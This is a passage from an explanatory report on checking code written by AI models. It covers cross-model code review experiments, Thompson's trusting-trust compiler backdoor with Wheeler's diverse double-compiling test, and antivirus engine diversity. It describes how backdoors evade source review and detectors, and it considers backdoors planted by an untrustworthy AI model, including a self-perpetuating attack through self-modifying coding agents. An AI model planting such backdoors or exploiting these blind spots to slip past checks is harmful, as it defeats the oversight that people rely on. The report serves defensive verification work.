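The reverse pairing shows that a reviewer needs more than a different background. The two models differ equally whichever one reviews, but when GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus 4.7's drafts, ten fewer problems were solved than with no review. Part of the reason is that only ten of the drafts were wrong, so any reviewer had more correct drafts to break than wrong ones to fix. But Opus 4.7, reviewing its own drafts, fixed three of the ten, as GPT-5.5 did, and broke only three correct ones. GPT-5.5 did worse because it broke 13.

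Ability is the most likely explanation, since Opus 4.7 was the better programmer. Xiang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Theo Olausson and colleagues in which the largest gains came when a stronger model repaired a weaker one's drafts. They also note that Opus 4.7 took 86 seconds per draft, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5, so Opus 4.7 may have done more checking as it wrote and left less for a reviewer to find. But because the two models differ in ability, the experiment can't show how much of Opus 4.7's advantage as a reviewer came from being a better programmer rather than from being a different model from the writer. Separating these effects would require a different model that is no better at programming than the writer.

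The instructions may have caused some of the damage. The reviewer had to produce a whole program every time and was not required to decide first whether the draft needed changing. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding medians with a different one that failed. In ordinary code review, the author could have rejected that suggestion. In at least one of the fixes, Opus 4.7 only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading GPT-5.5's answer.

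Xiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 tends to rewrite drafts while Opus 4.7 repairs a single flaw. They did not measure this, and their own table lists their example of Opus 4.7 making such a repair as GPT-5.5 reviewing itself.

No combination of writer and reviewer beat Opus 4.7 working alone. When GPT-5.5 wrote the program and Opus 4.7 reviewed it, the pair solved two fewer problems than Opus 4.7 alone and cost about twice as much, at $0.44 per problem. As with voting, choosing a better writer may therefore help more than adding a second model.

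### A better reviewer or a different one

A model's ability affects how well it reviews code, even among models from the same family. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) compared a stronger and a weaker model in each of two families. The stronger models wrongly rejected 3.8% and 9.4% of correct programs, while the weaker ones rejected 18.6% and 18.4%. Reasoning effort also made a difference in *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), where each of three Claude models accepted fewer plausible but wrong patches at high effort than at low effort. An operator can therefore improve review without adding a second company's model.

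*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews so that each arrangement had the same number of chances to find an error. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then deliberately added five errors to each of the 30 artifacts. These 150 errors imitated ordinary mistakes, such as false statements, contradictions and missing functions. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed the artifacts in 900 sessions, 90 under each of ten sets of conditions.

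In the first run, a Claude review in a fresh session found 56 errors and a GPT-5.4 review found 64. Both found the same 35, so together they found

56 + 64 − 35 = 85 errors, or 56.7%.

Two Claude reviews together found 64 errors, or 42.7%. The mixed pair's gain of 14 percentage points over them is statistically significant, but it doesn't show that using different models helped. A single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as the two Claude reviews combined, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, and the mixed pair found 82 on the same artifacts, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

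The first run was also favourable. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

The two models tended to miss the same errors. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors but 69% of those Claude missed. If their misses had been independent, the pair would have found about 96 errors instead of 85. Adding a review by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

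A weak reviewer added little, even when its findings differed from the other reviewer's. Of the errors found by either of two Claude reviews, 52% were found by both. For Claude and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share was 37%. But this overlap was low partly because Gemini 2.5 Flash found fewer errors, at 20% to 24% per session compared with 27% for Claude.

The results for code were less favourable to outside models than the overall figures. GPT-5.4 found 40% of the errors in code and Claude found 37%, but only 36% of GPT-5.4's findings matched a planted error, compared with 47% of Claude's. On a score that combines the two measures, same-model review did best on code, while on tutorials all six arrangements with an outside model beat all four same-model arrangements. Song reports no statistical test of these differences.

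Different training data can also cause false positives. Song attributed 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false positives to the reviewer's training data. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool did not exist, apparently because it was unfamiliar.

Several weaknesses make the 14-point gain hard to rely on. Song worked alone, and only a third of the artifacts were code. The Claude reviews came from earlier work, and the session that ran them transcribed the results without keeping the raw output. Song discarded one run after discovering that 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. Song describes the remaining Claude records as unverified.

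The scoring may also have favoured the outside models. A program matched each finding to the planted errors, partly by comparing keywords with descriptions in Korean. In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, while the other models wrote mostly in Korean. The program could also count a finding as correct if it gave the right line without identifying the error, and nobody checked the matches by hand. When Song repeated the comparison with published data from another benchmark, the mixed pair found 0.5 percentage points more errors than two same-model reviews, which is indistinguishable from no gain.

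### Lenient and strict reviewers

A larger experiment used mistakes that models had made in real projects. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten models work through series of 20 requests on open-source Python projects. After each request, tests from the project's developers checked the code, but the models never saw the tests or the results.

Cuadron and Gupta then took 109 wrong implementations by each of the ten models and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every model reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told which model had written them. Unlike the reviewers in Xiang's experiment, they could write and run tests. Their verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

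| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
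| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

Seven reviewers were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. It was rare for any reviewer to both reject the wrong implementation in a pair and accept the correct one (last column).

A strict reviewer can look effective if nobody counts its false positives. GPT-6 Astra rejected about 60% of the wrong code, far more than Opus 5.5's 23%, but it also rejected 58% of the correct code. In the original runs, about 8.6% of requests introduced a new failure. Among 1,000 submissions with that failure rate, GPT-6 Astra would raise about 585 alarms, of which about 51 (9%) would be right, barely better than picking submissions at random. Opus 5.5 would raise about 91 alarms, of which about 20 (22%) would be right, but it would miss about 66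 of the 86 wrong submissions.

These results look much worse than those of Xiang and colleagues, whose reviewers fixed most of GPT-5.5's wrong drafts. The tasks probably explain much of the gap. A contest problem states everything the program must do, and GPT-5.5's drafts went straight to a reviewer. In the larger experiment, the models had tested their code before almost every submission, so the remaining mistakes were ones their tests had missed. Some implementations also met the current request but broke something from an earlier one, which is hard to notice when reviewing one request at a time.

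Problems with the tests may account for some of the reviewers' apparent errors. Cuadron and Gupta used two models to investigate all 4,787 failures in the original runs. These models attributed 795, about one in six, to tests that were stricter than the written request or conflicted with it. A reviewer that accepted code that failed one of these tests may have been right that the code met the request. But these tests can't explain why the strict reviewers rejected so much code that passed.

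### Models are easier on their own code

The three GPT reviewers were much more lenient with their own code, even though they weren't told it was theirs. Each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. Each rejected 14% to 34% of its own correct implementations, compared with 45% to 61% of other models'.

Among the lenient reviewers, Opus 5.5 favoured its own code the most, accepting 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models'. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 favoured their own code by four or five percentage points, and the other four showed no clear preference.

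One possible explanation is that a model interprets a request the same way when it reviews as when it writes, so code based on its own interpretation looks right even if that interpretation is wrong. Xiang's results fit this explanation, although the numbers are small. GPT-5.5 broke 12% of Opus 4.7's correct drafts and 7% of its own, and Opus 4.7 broke 6% of GPT-5.5's correct drafts and 3% of its own.

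The GPT results are weaker evidence for cross-model review than they first appear. When the GPT models reviewed other models' code instead of their own, they accepted wrong code less often, by 30 to 36 percentage points, but they also rejected correct code more often, by 27 to 31 points. Most of the change therefore came from rejecting more code overall rather than from better telling correct code from wrong code.

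*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives better evidence that a checker can help because it differs from the solver. It tested twelve models from four families as both solvers and checkers. Models tended to accept wrong solutions when they checked their own work or the work of a model from the same family. The study measured the benefit of checking by comparing how often accepted solutions were right with how often the solver was right overall, so rejecting more solutions at random would not improve a checker's result.

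Checkers from other model families helped less the more their own solutions resembled the solver's. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own work and the most from a checker in another family. A reviewer that differs from the solver can therefore be worth using, provided it is also good at the task.

### Why running the code is not enough

In 94% to 98% of reviews, the reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment ran tests that exercised the code. These tests barely helped, as the acceptance and rejection rates in those reviews were within two percentage points of the overall rates.

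A test needs an expected answer, and a model that has misunderstood the request will write a test that expects the wrong answer. The models that wrote the code had this problem too. They ran tests for 97% of requests, but submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. When four models wrote tests from the specification alone, their tests passed the developers' correct code only 30% to 56% of the time.

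A reviewer that is allowed to run code may still not test the program it was given. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, a coding agent reviewed 300 short programs. It rejected all 157 faulty ones, but also 26 of the 143 correct ones. It ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of these it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that. It ran the program as given just once, so nearly all its verdicts on the original code were based on judgment rather than a test.

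A relevant test can provide much stronger evidence, especially when it fails. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) had models generate tests for proposed bug fixes and kept only those that failed on the original, unfixed code. Rejecting a fix because it still failed such a test was right 82% of the time, but accepting one because it passed was right only 30% of the time. Passing is weaker evidence because one generated test covers only a small part of what the code must do, whereas one failure is enough to reveal a problem.

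### What an outside check added

The hidden tests in Cuadron and Gupta's study encoded the developers' own account of what the code should do, which the reviewers lacked. To measure how much this information helped, Cuadron and Gupta repeated the original runs with one change. If any hidden tests failed after a request, the model received a message stating only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the code before the next request.

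Even this raised the share of newly failing tests that passed after the next request, from between 8% and 30%, depending on the model, to between 28% and 60%. It also raised the share of 20-request series that ended with all tests passing from 51% to 59% on average. That gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points and was statistically clear for seven of the ten models. But the repairs also increased the share of series in which a model broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 points.

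Restarting a model on the same broken code without telling it that something had failed did not help, so the benefit came from the information, not from a fresh attempt. More specific information helped more. In one round, Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its failures when told which tests had failed, compared with 16.8% when told only that something had failed. Repeating the less specific message up to four times raised that rate to only 28.8%.

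An outside check can be useful even if it makes some mistakes. In a separate trial with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, Cuadron and Gupta had the check catch every failure but also reject some correct submissions at random. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the completion rate by at most two percentage points. Rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit. For GPT-5.6, the completion rate fell from 60% with a perfect check to 47%, close to the 44% with no check.

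The strict reviewers rejected correct code about that often, and they also accepted 40% to 55% of the wrong code, while the simulated check accepted none. A strict reviewer would therefore probably help even less than the simulated check did.

Developers rarely have a hidden set of correct tests for work that an agent has just begun. Cuadron and Gupta therefore advise users to try each feature before asking for the next one and to describe what went wrong. A user who knows what the feature should do can notice a mistake that both the writing model and its reviewer missed.

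## Compilers that hide a backdoor, and checking them with a second compiler

The models in the review experiments read source code, the text that a programmer or a model writes. Before a computer runs that code, a program called a compiler translates it into an executable, a file of instructions that a processor can carry out. If someone has tampered with the compiler, the executable can contain a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code, so even a perfect reviewer of that code would miss it. Joseph and Avizienis raised this threat in 1988. There is now a test for such tampering that uses a second compiler to check the first, but it works on a different principle from voting or review.

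### A backdoor that is missing from the source code

Developers usually write a compiler in the language it translates, so they need an existing compiler to build a new one. The Multics operating system, for example, had a PL/I compiler that was itself written in PL/I. After examining the security of Multics, Paul Karger and Roger Schell warned in 1974 that a backdoor in that compiler could persist even when somebody recompiled the compiler, as Wheeler (2009) recounts in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*.

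Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, made the problem famous in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He described a compiler with two hidden behaviours. When it compiled the program that logs users in, it added a backdoor for Thompson. When it compiled a compiler, it gave the new compiler both hidden behaviours. Thompson could then remove both from the source code, and each new version of the compiler would still inherit them from the executable that built it. This is now called the trusting-trust attack.

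Suppose the login function from the earlier example and the compiler's source code are both sound, but the compiler's executable has been altered. When it compiles the login program, it adds code that accepts a secret password. A reviewer who reads the source code of both programs will find nothing wrong. Recompiling the compiler from its clean source doesn't help if the only compiler available is the altered one.

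Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* relays his account of how it ended. A bug made the altered compiler grow by one byte every time someone recompiled it. The group noticed this and experimented until the attack stopped working, but Thompson is not sure they ever realised what they had found.

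Other checks are also weak against the attack. Reading a compiler's executable is impractical because industrial compilers are huge and change often. Ordinary testing is unlikely to include the few inputs that trigger the attack. Many developers run a bootstrap test, in which they compile the compiler with itself repeatedly and check that successive generations are identical. An altered compiler can pass this test because it copies the alteration into each generation.

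Attackers have tampered with real programming tools, though not always in the self-perpetuating way that Thompson described. The Win32.Induc virus, discovered in 2009, modified installed copies of the Delphi compiler so that they infected every program they compiled. A tampered copy of Apple's programming tools, discovered in 2015, inserted malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps that developers built with it.

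The attack can also target software other than compilers. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* that an alteration to an ordinary build tool can persist while the NixOS operating system rebuilds itself from clean source. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) applied Thompson's idea to AI coding agents that modify themselves and found such an attack possible but not certain to succeed.

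### Compiling the compiler twice

Henry Spencer, a programmer, suggested a countermeasure in a short online post in 1998. Wheeler developed the idea, named it diverse double-compiling and published it in 2005, then extended and proved it in his dissertation.

Suppose a company has downloaded the executable of a compiler, A, and its source code, S. A's makers say they built A by compiling S with an earlier copy of the same compiler. The company wants to know whether A does anything that S does not call for. It also has T, an unrelated compiler for the same language, which it can use to test A in four steps.

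1. The company compiles S with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, the company probably has the wrong source code or the wrong settings and should sort that out first.
2. It compiles S with T. The result, Stage 1, is a working compiler.
3. It compiles S again, this time with Stage 1. The result is Stage 2.
4. It compares Stage 2 with A, bit for bit.

Stage 1 will almost certainly differ from A, because T translates source code into machine instructions in its own way. The test requires Stage 1 and an honest A to do the same job, since both are translations of S. Wheeler complains that readers keep misunderstanding this and think the test requires two compilers to produce the same output.

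Wheeler explains this with a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two C compilers will translate it into different executables, but both executables must print 4. A compiler's output is itself an executable, so if two correct translations of S both receive S as input, they must produce the same executable, bit for bit. One of those outputs is Stage 2, and if the makers' account is true, the other is A.

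In symbols, let c(s, b) be the executable that results from compiling source s with compiler b. Then

Stage 1 = c(S, T)

Stage 2 = c(S, Stage 1) = c(S, c(S, T)),

and the test asks whether Stage 2 = A. The outcome depends on whether someone has altered A.

| Step | If A is honest | If A carries a self-perpetuating backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| A compiles S | Identical to A | Identical to A, backdoor included |
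| T compiles S into Stage 1 | Different from A, but does the same job | Different from A, and lacks the backdoor |
| Stage 1 compiles S into Stage 2 | Identical to A | Lacks the backdoor, so differs from A |

The 2005 version covered only compilers that had compiled themselves, as A supposedly did. Wheeler's dissertation also covers a compiler built with a different one. If the source code of that parent compiler is P, the company first compiles P with T, and the test becomes c(S, c(P, T)) = A.

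### What the proof assumes

Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to show that if Stage 2 is identical to A, then A does exactly what S specifies. A separate program checked each step of the proof. The proof assumes that T translates S correctly, that S is the source of a compiler that can compile S, and that nobody has tampered with the computers or the comparison in a way that affects the result.

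That proof would be of little use if honest compilers usually failed the test, so Wheeler also proved that an honest A will always match if two more conditions hold. First, the compiler described by S must be deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input. T doesn't have to be deterministic. Second, A must really have been built from S, with the settings the company is using.

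If either of these two extra conditions fails, an honest compiler may not match, which is a false positive. The failure can't make a tampered compiler pass, because the proof that a match is meaningful does not depend on either condition.

T can be slow, lack most features, mistranslate many other programs and even contain backdoors, as long as it translates S correctly. If a bug in T does affect how it translates S, the likely result is a broken Stage 1 or a mismatch, which someone will have to investigate. A tampered A would pass only if T caused exactly the same alteration to appear in Stage 2. A programming mistake is very unlikely to do that, because a self-perpetuating backdoor takes skilled work. In practice, the most important requirement is therefore that T does not contain a backdoor matching the one in A.

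This requirement is much weaker than failure independence, which concerns every input the programs might receive. In the example, only the input S matters. A and T could mistranslate thousands of other programs in the same way, perhaps because part of the language is confusing, and T would still be a good check on A. Wheeler addresses the Knight–Leveson results in his dissertation, and his examiners included Paul Ammann, who had worked with Knight on the missile programs. He concedes that the results apply if both compilers mistranslate S in the same way, in which case the test would pass a faulty executable. He thinks this is rare in mature compilers, and it would be an accident rather than the attack the test is meant to detect.

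The danger that remains is that one attacker has tampered with both compilers. Wheeler suggests several ways to make this less likely:

- T can come from a different organisation and share no code with A.
- T can be much older than A, since an attacker would have had to prepare it for a compiler that did not yet exist.
- The company can run the test on a different type of computer.
- It can repeat the test with several second compilers, or write one of its own and keep it secret.

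Attackers usually have the advantage in computer security because they need to find only one weak point, but here the company chooses T, and can do so after the attack, so the attacker must have tampered with every compiler the company might choose.

The company could instead use T for all its work, but T may be too slow or limited for that, and the company would again be trusting one compiler with no second compiler to check it.

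### TinyCC, Lisp and GCC

Wheeler tried the method on four executables. Two were C compilers, the small TinyCC and the widely used GCC. The other two were versions of a small Lisp compiler, one clean and one deliberately corrupted, both adapted from work by Wolfgang Goerigk.

| Compiler under test (A) | Second compiler (T) | First comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyCC 0.9.22 | GCC 3.4.3 | Different | Identical after small changes to the source |
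| Honest Lisp compiler | GNU Clisp | Identical | Passed |
| Corrupted Lisp compiler | GNU Clisp | Different | The difference exposed the backdoor |
| C compiler of GCC 3.0.4 | Intel's compiler, version 11.0 | Different | Identical after corrections to the build process |

TinyCC did not match at first for two reasons, neither of them malicious. One was a bug in TinyCC, the suspect compiler. Its source code tests whether a number is small enough for a short form of certain instructions, and TinyCC mistranslated this test when it compiled itself. As a result, a TinyCC that GCC had compiled used three bytes for some instructions, while a TinyCC that had compiled itself used six. Both forms do the same thing, but the files differ. Wheeler found the bug only because he was looking for the cause of the mismatch.

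The other cause was that TinyCC stored certain ten-byte numbers in twelve-byte spaces and never set the last two bytes, which held whatever was already in memory. After Wheeler rewrote the source code to avoid both problems, the files were identical. GCC had also compiled the first TinyCC in the chain that led to the one he tested, so a backdoor from GCC could have been present on both sides of the comparison. The trial therefore shows that the procedure works, but it is weak evidence that this copy of TinyCC had no backdoor.

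GCC is a far larger program. Wheeler and a colleague first tried to reproduce a copy that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but Fedora had not recorded in enough detail how it built the compiler. Wheeler then built his own copy so that he would know every setting. His choice of version was limited because Intel's compiler could not easily compile several newer ones.

The files still differed at first, partly because GCC stored the name of the folder it was built in, so that name had to be the same every time. Another cause took much longer to find. According to GCC's instructions, a full build would recompile everything with the new compiler, but the build process reused one library from the previous round, so the finished executable contained code from two compilers. After Wheeler forced the build to recompile the library, the files matched exactly. He excluded the other programs that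 GCC relies on from the test, such as the linker that joins pieces of compiled code, so the match does not show that they are free of backdoors.

Of the four compilers, only the corrupted Lisp compiler had a deliberate backdoor. Like the honest one, it could compile the clean source code and reproduce itself. But it did not match Stage 2, and the difference between the files showed that it was looking for a login program. Because this was a single small compiler that its author had built to demonstrate the attack, the main evidence that the test detects backdoors is the proof. The trials with C compilers show that the test is feasible and that mismatches are common even without a backdoor.

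### A match does not make the source honest

According to Wheeler, a match shows that the executable corresponds to the source code, so a reviewer who reads the source code is reading what the computer will run. It does not show that the source code is free of bugs or backdoors. If S contains a backdoor, T will translate it faithfully, Stage 2 will contain it, and the test will pass.

A match on one release also doesn't show that the next one is free of a backdoor. Wheeler recommends running the test on every release before that release is used to compile other software. A mismatch alone doesn't show whether the cause is an attack, a bug or a missing setting.

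This limit matters for code from an AI model that may not be trustworthy. In Thompson's attack, the source code is clean and the executable is corrupt. A flaw written by a model would be in the source code itself, so checking that the executable matches the source would not reveal it. Someone still has to read the code or compare it with another version.

### Why the comparison doesn't carry over to two models' programs

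Suppose two models each write the login function from the same specification. Their source code and executables will differ in many places, so a bit-for-bit comparison would nearly always show a difference, whether or not one function had a backdoor.

Diverse double-compiling avoids this problem because S determines both sides of the comparison, instead of two authors each writing one. T's way of translating code affects Stage 1 but not Stage 2. A specification is much looser than source code, since it leaves open the program's structure and often some of its behaviour. The method also depends on A being a compiler, which can take its own source code as input and produce an executable. A login function only accepts or refuses users, so it produces no executable to compare.

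That leaves comparing what the two functions do. No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave alike. If a program D could do this, someone could write two programs that each run D on the pair, then behave differently from each other if D reports that they are equivalent and identically if it reports that they are not. D would be wrong about that pair.

Checking equivalence can be easier for specific pairs of programs, as the formal check in the Galápagos project showed. *Levels of Binary Equivalence for the Comparison of Binaries from Alternative Builds* (2024) argues that recognising even some equivalent executables is useful, because it removes false alarms when comparing separate builds of the same source code. But two models can write sound functions from the same specification that are not equivalent, and an equivalence check would then flag both.

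Testers can usually only try inputs, which is unlikely to expose a secret password. But two identical executables behave alike on every input, including those nobody has tried.

### Reproducible and bootstrappable builds

Exact comparison requires reproducible builds, in which the same source code and tools always produce identical files, no matter who runs the build or where. Anyone can then rebuild a published program and confirm that it came from the published source code. Early work on reproducible builds for Debian led to the Reproducible Builds project, which many other software projects have since joined.

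*Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) points out that reproducible builds alone do not stop a trusting-trust attack. If everyone rebuilds a program with the same altered compiler, everyone gets the same backdoor and the files all match. Catching the backdoor requires using a different compiler somewhere in the process.

Progress toward reproducible builds has been uneven. *Nix* (2026) describes a study of more than 700,000 packages from the collection behind NixOS, dating from 2017 to 2023. Between 69% and 91% were reproducible, depending on the date, and the share tended to rise over time. A common cause of failure was a build time stored in the output. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026) examined software that developers package with Docker, a tool that bundles a program with everything it needs to run. Only 2.7% of builds gave identical results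 without changes, and 78.7% still differed in content after the researchers tried to remove the less important differences. For older Android apps, the main obstacle is that they are often difficult to rebuild at all, according to *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026).

These figures affect how strongly a mismatch between two files suggests tampering. A mismatch deserves investigation when nearly all untampered builds reproduce, but it is hardly evidence of tampering when most of them don't.

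Bootstrappable builds address the question of which compiler to start from. Every operating system built from source code needs a few ready-made executables to start the build. NixOS starts with about twenty, according to Malka and colleagues. Bootstrappable builds aim to make this starting set as small as possible, so that less of the system depends on files that nobody can realistically inspect.

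The first public use of diverse double-compiling that Wheeler knows of, besides his own, was on GNU Mes, a small C compiler. Its developers built it on three systems (Guix, Nix and Debian) with three major versions of GCC, and later with TinyCC. The resulting executable was identical every time. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because three of the builds used versions of the same compiler and the systems shared many components. Comparing those three builds could have missed an alteration present in all three versions of GCC.

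### Compilers written by AI

Wheeler expected some people to struggle to find a second compiler, especially for an uncommon language, and suggested they could write one. AI has made writing a compiler much cheaper. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 AI agents spent about $20,000 writing a 100,000-line C compiler that can compile Linux 6.9.

The compiler also makes mistakes. Regehr (2026), in *claude c compiler*, cites tests in which it mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one random program generator and 5 of 101 from another. Those error rates would be alarming in a compiler for everyday use, but they would not by themselves rule it out as T, because T only has to translate the suspect compiler's source code correctly. A mistake in that translation would probably cause a mismatch.

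A more serious concern would be whether the compiler is independent of GCC. It is written in Rust, so a Rust compiler produces its executable. But *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) notes that the compiler relies on GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished executable. A company using it to test GCC would therefore have to replace those tools or check them separately.

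No published test of this kind appears to have used an AI-written compiler as the second compiler. The closest case is TinyMonOS, a small operating system for which Claude wrote all the code, including the compiler, assembler and linker. Monperrus used GCC once, to compile the first generation of these tools. The first generation then compiled the second, which compiled the third. The second and third generations were identical.

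Monperrus takes this match as evidence that the result no longer depends on the human-written compiler. The match does show that the second generation's instructions come from the new compiler's own way of translating code, but this is the bootstrap test, which a self-perpetuating alteration can pass. If GCC had put one into the first generation, the second and third would both contain it and still be identical. Probably nobody had prepared GCC to attack a compiler that did not yet exist, but the match does not rule this out. Diverse double-compiling would repeat the process with an unrelated compiler in place of GCC and check whether it produced the same second generation.

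## Many detectors looking for planted malicious code: antivirus engines and BinaryAudit

Diverse double-compiling can confirm that an executable matches its source code, but somebody still has to look for malicious code in one of them. Antivirus companies have done this for decades, each with its own detection program, or engine. Because dozens of engines can scan the same file, researchers can count how often several of them miss the same malware (software written to do harm). These counts show whether different detectors share blind spots for deliberately harmful code.

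### Ten engines, the same files

In *CloudAV* (2008), Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian applied the idea of N-version programming to antivirus software. Their system sent every new program to a central service, where ten engines from different vendors examined it, while most computers ran a single engine. They tested the engines on 7,220 malware samples from a single year and averaged the results over every possible group of engines. A group detected a sample if at least one of its engines raised an alarm.

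| Engines in the group | Missed, samples up to three months old | Up to one month old | Up to one week old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.1% | 36.9% | 40.4% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 19.0% | 22.4% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 12.2% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 7.6% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

Adding a second engine cut the miss rate on the newest samples from 40.4% to 22.4%. Going from five engines to ten helped much less.

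The engines' misses were far from independent. Given the engines' individual detection rates, an average pair would have missed about 16% of the newest samples if misses were independent, not much less than the 22% it actually missed. But all ten engines would have missed the same sample only about once in 18,000, and they actually did so once in 18. Pairs can therefore look almost independent even when a large group often fails together, much as Chen found with language models on mathematics problems.

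The blind spot is probably new malware, because antivirus engines rely heavily on signatures, which are patterns that a vendor writes after somebody has found a sample. An average engine detected 82% of the whole year's samples but only 52% of those less than a day old. All ten engines together detected 98% and 88%, respectively. Oberheide and colleagues ran a year of updates for one engine, McAfee, and found that it took an average of 48 days to start detecting the samples it eventually caught.

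A backdoor that a model writes into one company's program is most like the newest malware, because no antivirus vendor has seen it before. Even the 88% figure may be too optimistic for such a backdoor, since new malware samples are often variants of something vendors already know.

The choice of engines also mattered. On samples up to a week old, the best single engine detected 78.6%, the best group of three 93.6% and the worst group of three 69.1%, so three engines picked without testing could do worse than one good engine. A weak engine could still help, depending on the engine it was added to. The free engine ClamAV raised detection by about 25% when added to Avast, but by only 2% when added to Kaspersky.

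Each additional antivirus engine also gives an attacker another program to target. Antivirus programs contain security holes, and some malware exploits them to break into the computer that runs the scan. Oberheide and colleagues therefore ran every engine in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that an operator can throw away and restore.

### Requiring several engines to agree

With ten engines, there are also ten chances of a false positive. Oberheide and colleagues collected 12 harmless files that at least one engine had flagged, including printer drivers and password-recovery tools. They then raised the number of engines that had to agree before the system blocked a file.

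| Engines that must agree | Malware missed | Harmless files still blocked, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 12 |
| 2 | 3.7% | 5 |
| 3 | 4.8% | 2 |
| 4 | 6.1% | 0 |

Requiring four engines to agree removed every false positive in the set and lowered detection by less than four percentage points. Detection fell so little because most of the malware set off at least four engines. It might fall more for new malware, which fewer engines recognise. The 12 files can't be used to estimate how often harmless files cause alarms, because the researchers chose them for having caused one.

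Agreement between engines doesn't help when they are all suspicious for the same reason. During a six-month trial on a university campus, several engines flagged PsExec, a tool for controlling other computers remotely. Administrators use it for legitimate work and attackers use it for break-ins, so you can't tell from the file alone whether it is a threat. The researchers dismissed the alarm after checking who had run the tool and what that person had done with it.

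### Groups that caught everything

A larger comparison, *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, 2009), tested 32 engines on 1,599 samples. The samples came from attacks on decoy computers between February and August 2008. VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many vendors' engines, scanned each sample daily for about a month, and the researchers counted every scan separately.

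No engine detected everything, although the best one missed only 0.027% of scans. Only 163 of the 496 possible pairs (33%) did better than the best single engine, and 91 pairs (18%) missed nothing.

The benefit of pairing depended on how good the engines were. Gashi and colleagues identified 14 strong engines and six weak ones. Of the 91 pairs of strong engines, 46 caught everything, while 14 of the 15 pairs of weak engines still missed more than a tenth of scans. Some pairs did no better than the better engine alone, because the other engine caught nothing that the better one missed. This matches the results for accidental bugs, where a weak reviewer added little even when its findings differed.

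*Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) analysed larger groups of engines using the same data. It left out the six worst engines, on the grounds that no administrator would choose them and that including them would exaggerate the benefit of diversity. *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (Cukier, Gashi and colleagues, 2013) repeated the study with malware from August 2012 and again excluded engines that missed more than 10% of scans.

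| | Malware from 2008 | Malware from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,599 | 922 |
| Engines compared | 26 | 35 |
| Misses by the best engine | 0.027% | 0.005% |
| Pairs that caught everything | 25% | Under 12% |
| Groups of three that caught everything | 52% | Under 24% |
| Most engines that missed the same sample | 14 | 31 |

The individual engines had improved, but perfect groups had become rarer. The engines' blind spots had not necessarily become more alike in general, because a single sample that 31 of 35 engines miss is enough to keep 465 of the 595 possible pairs, or 78%, from being perfect. The share of perfect groups can therefore depend on one or two very difficult samples. But it does show what a determined attacker would look for, since one backdoor that nearly every detector misses is more useful than many that half of them miss.

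Requiring engines to agree made it harder to catch everything. In the 2012 data, a group needed about 15 engines for a 90% chance of catching everything if one alarm was enough, about 21 if two engines had to agree, and about 24 if three did. Neither study measured false positives, so they show how much detection suffers when agreement is required but not how many false positives it prevents.

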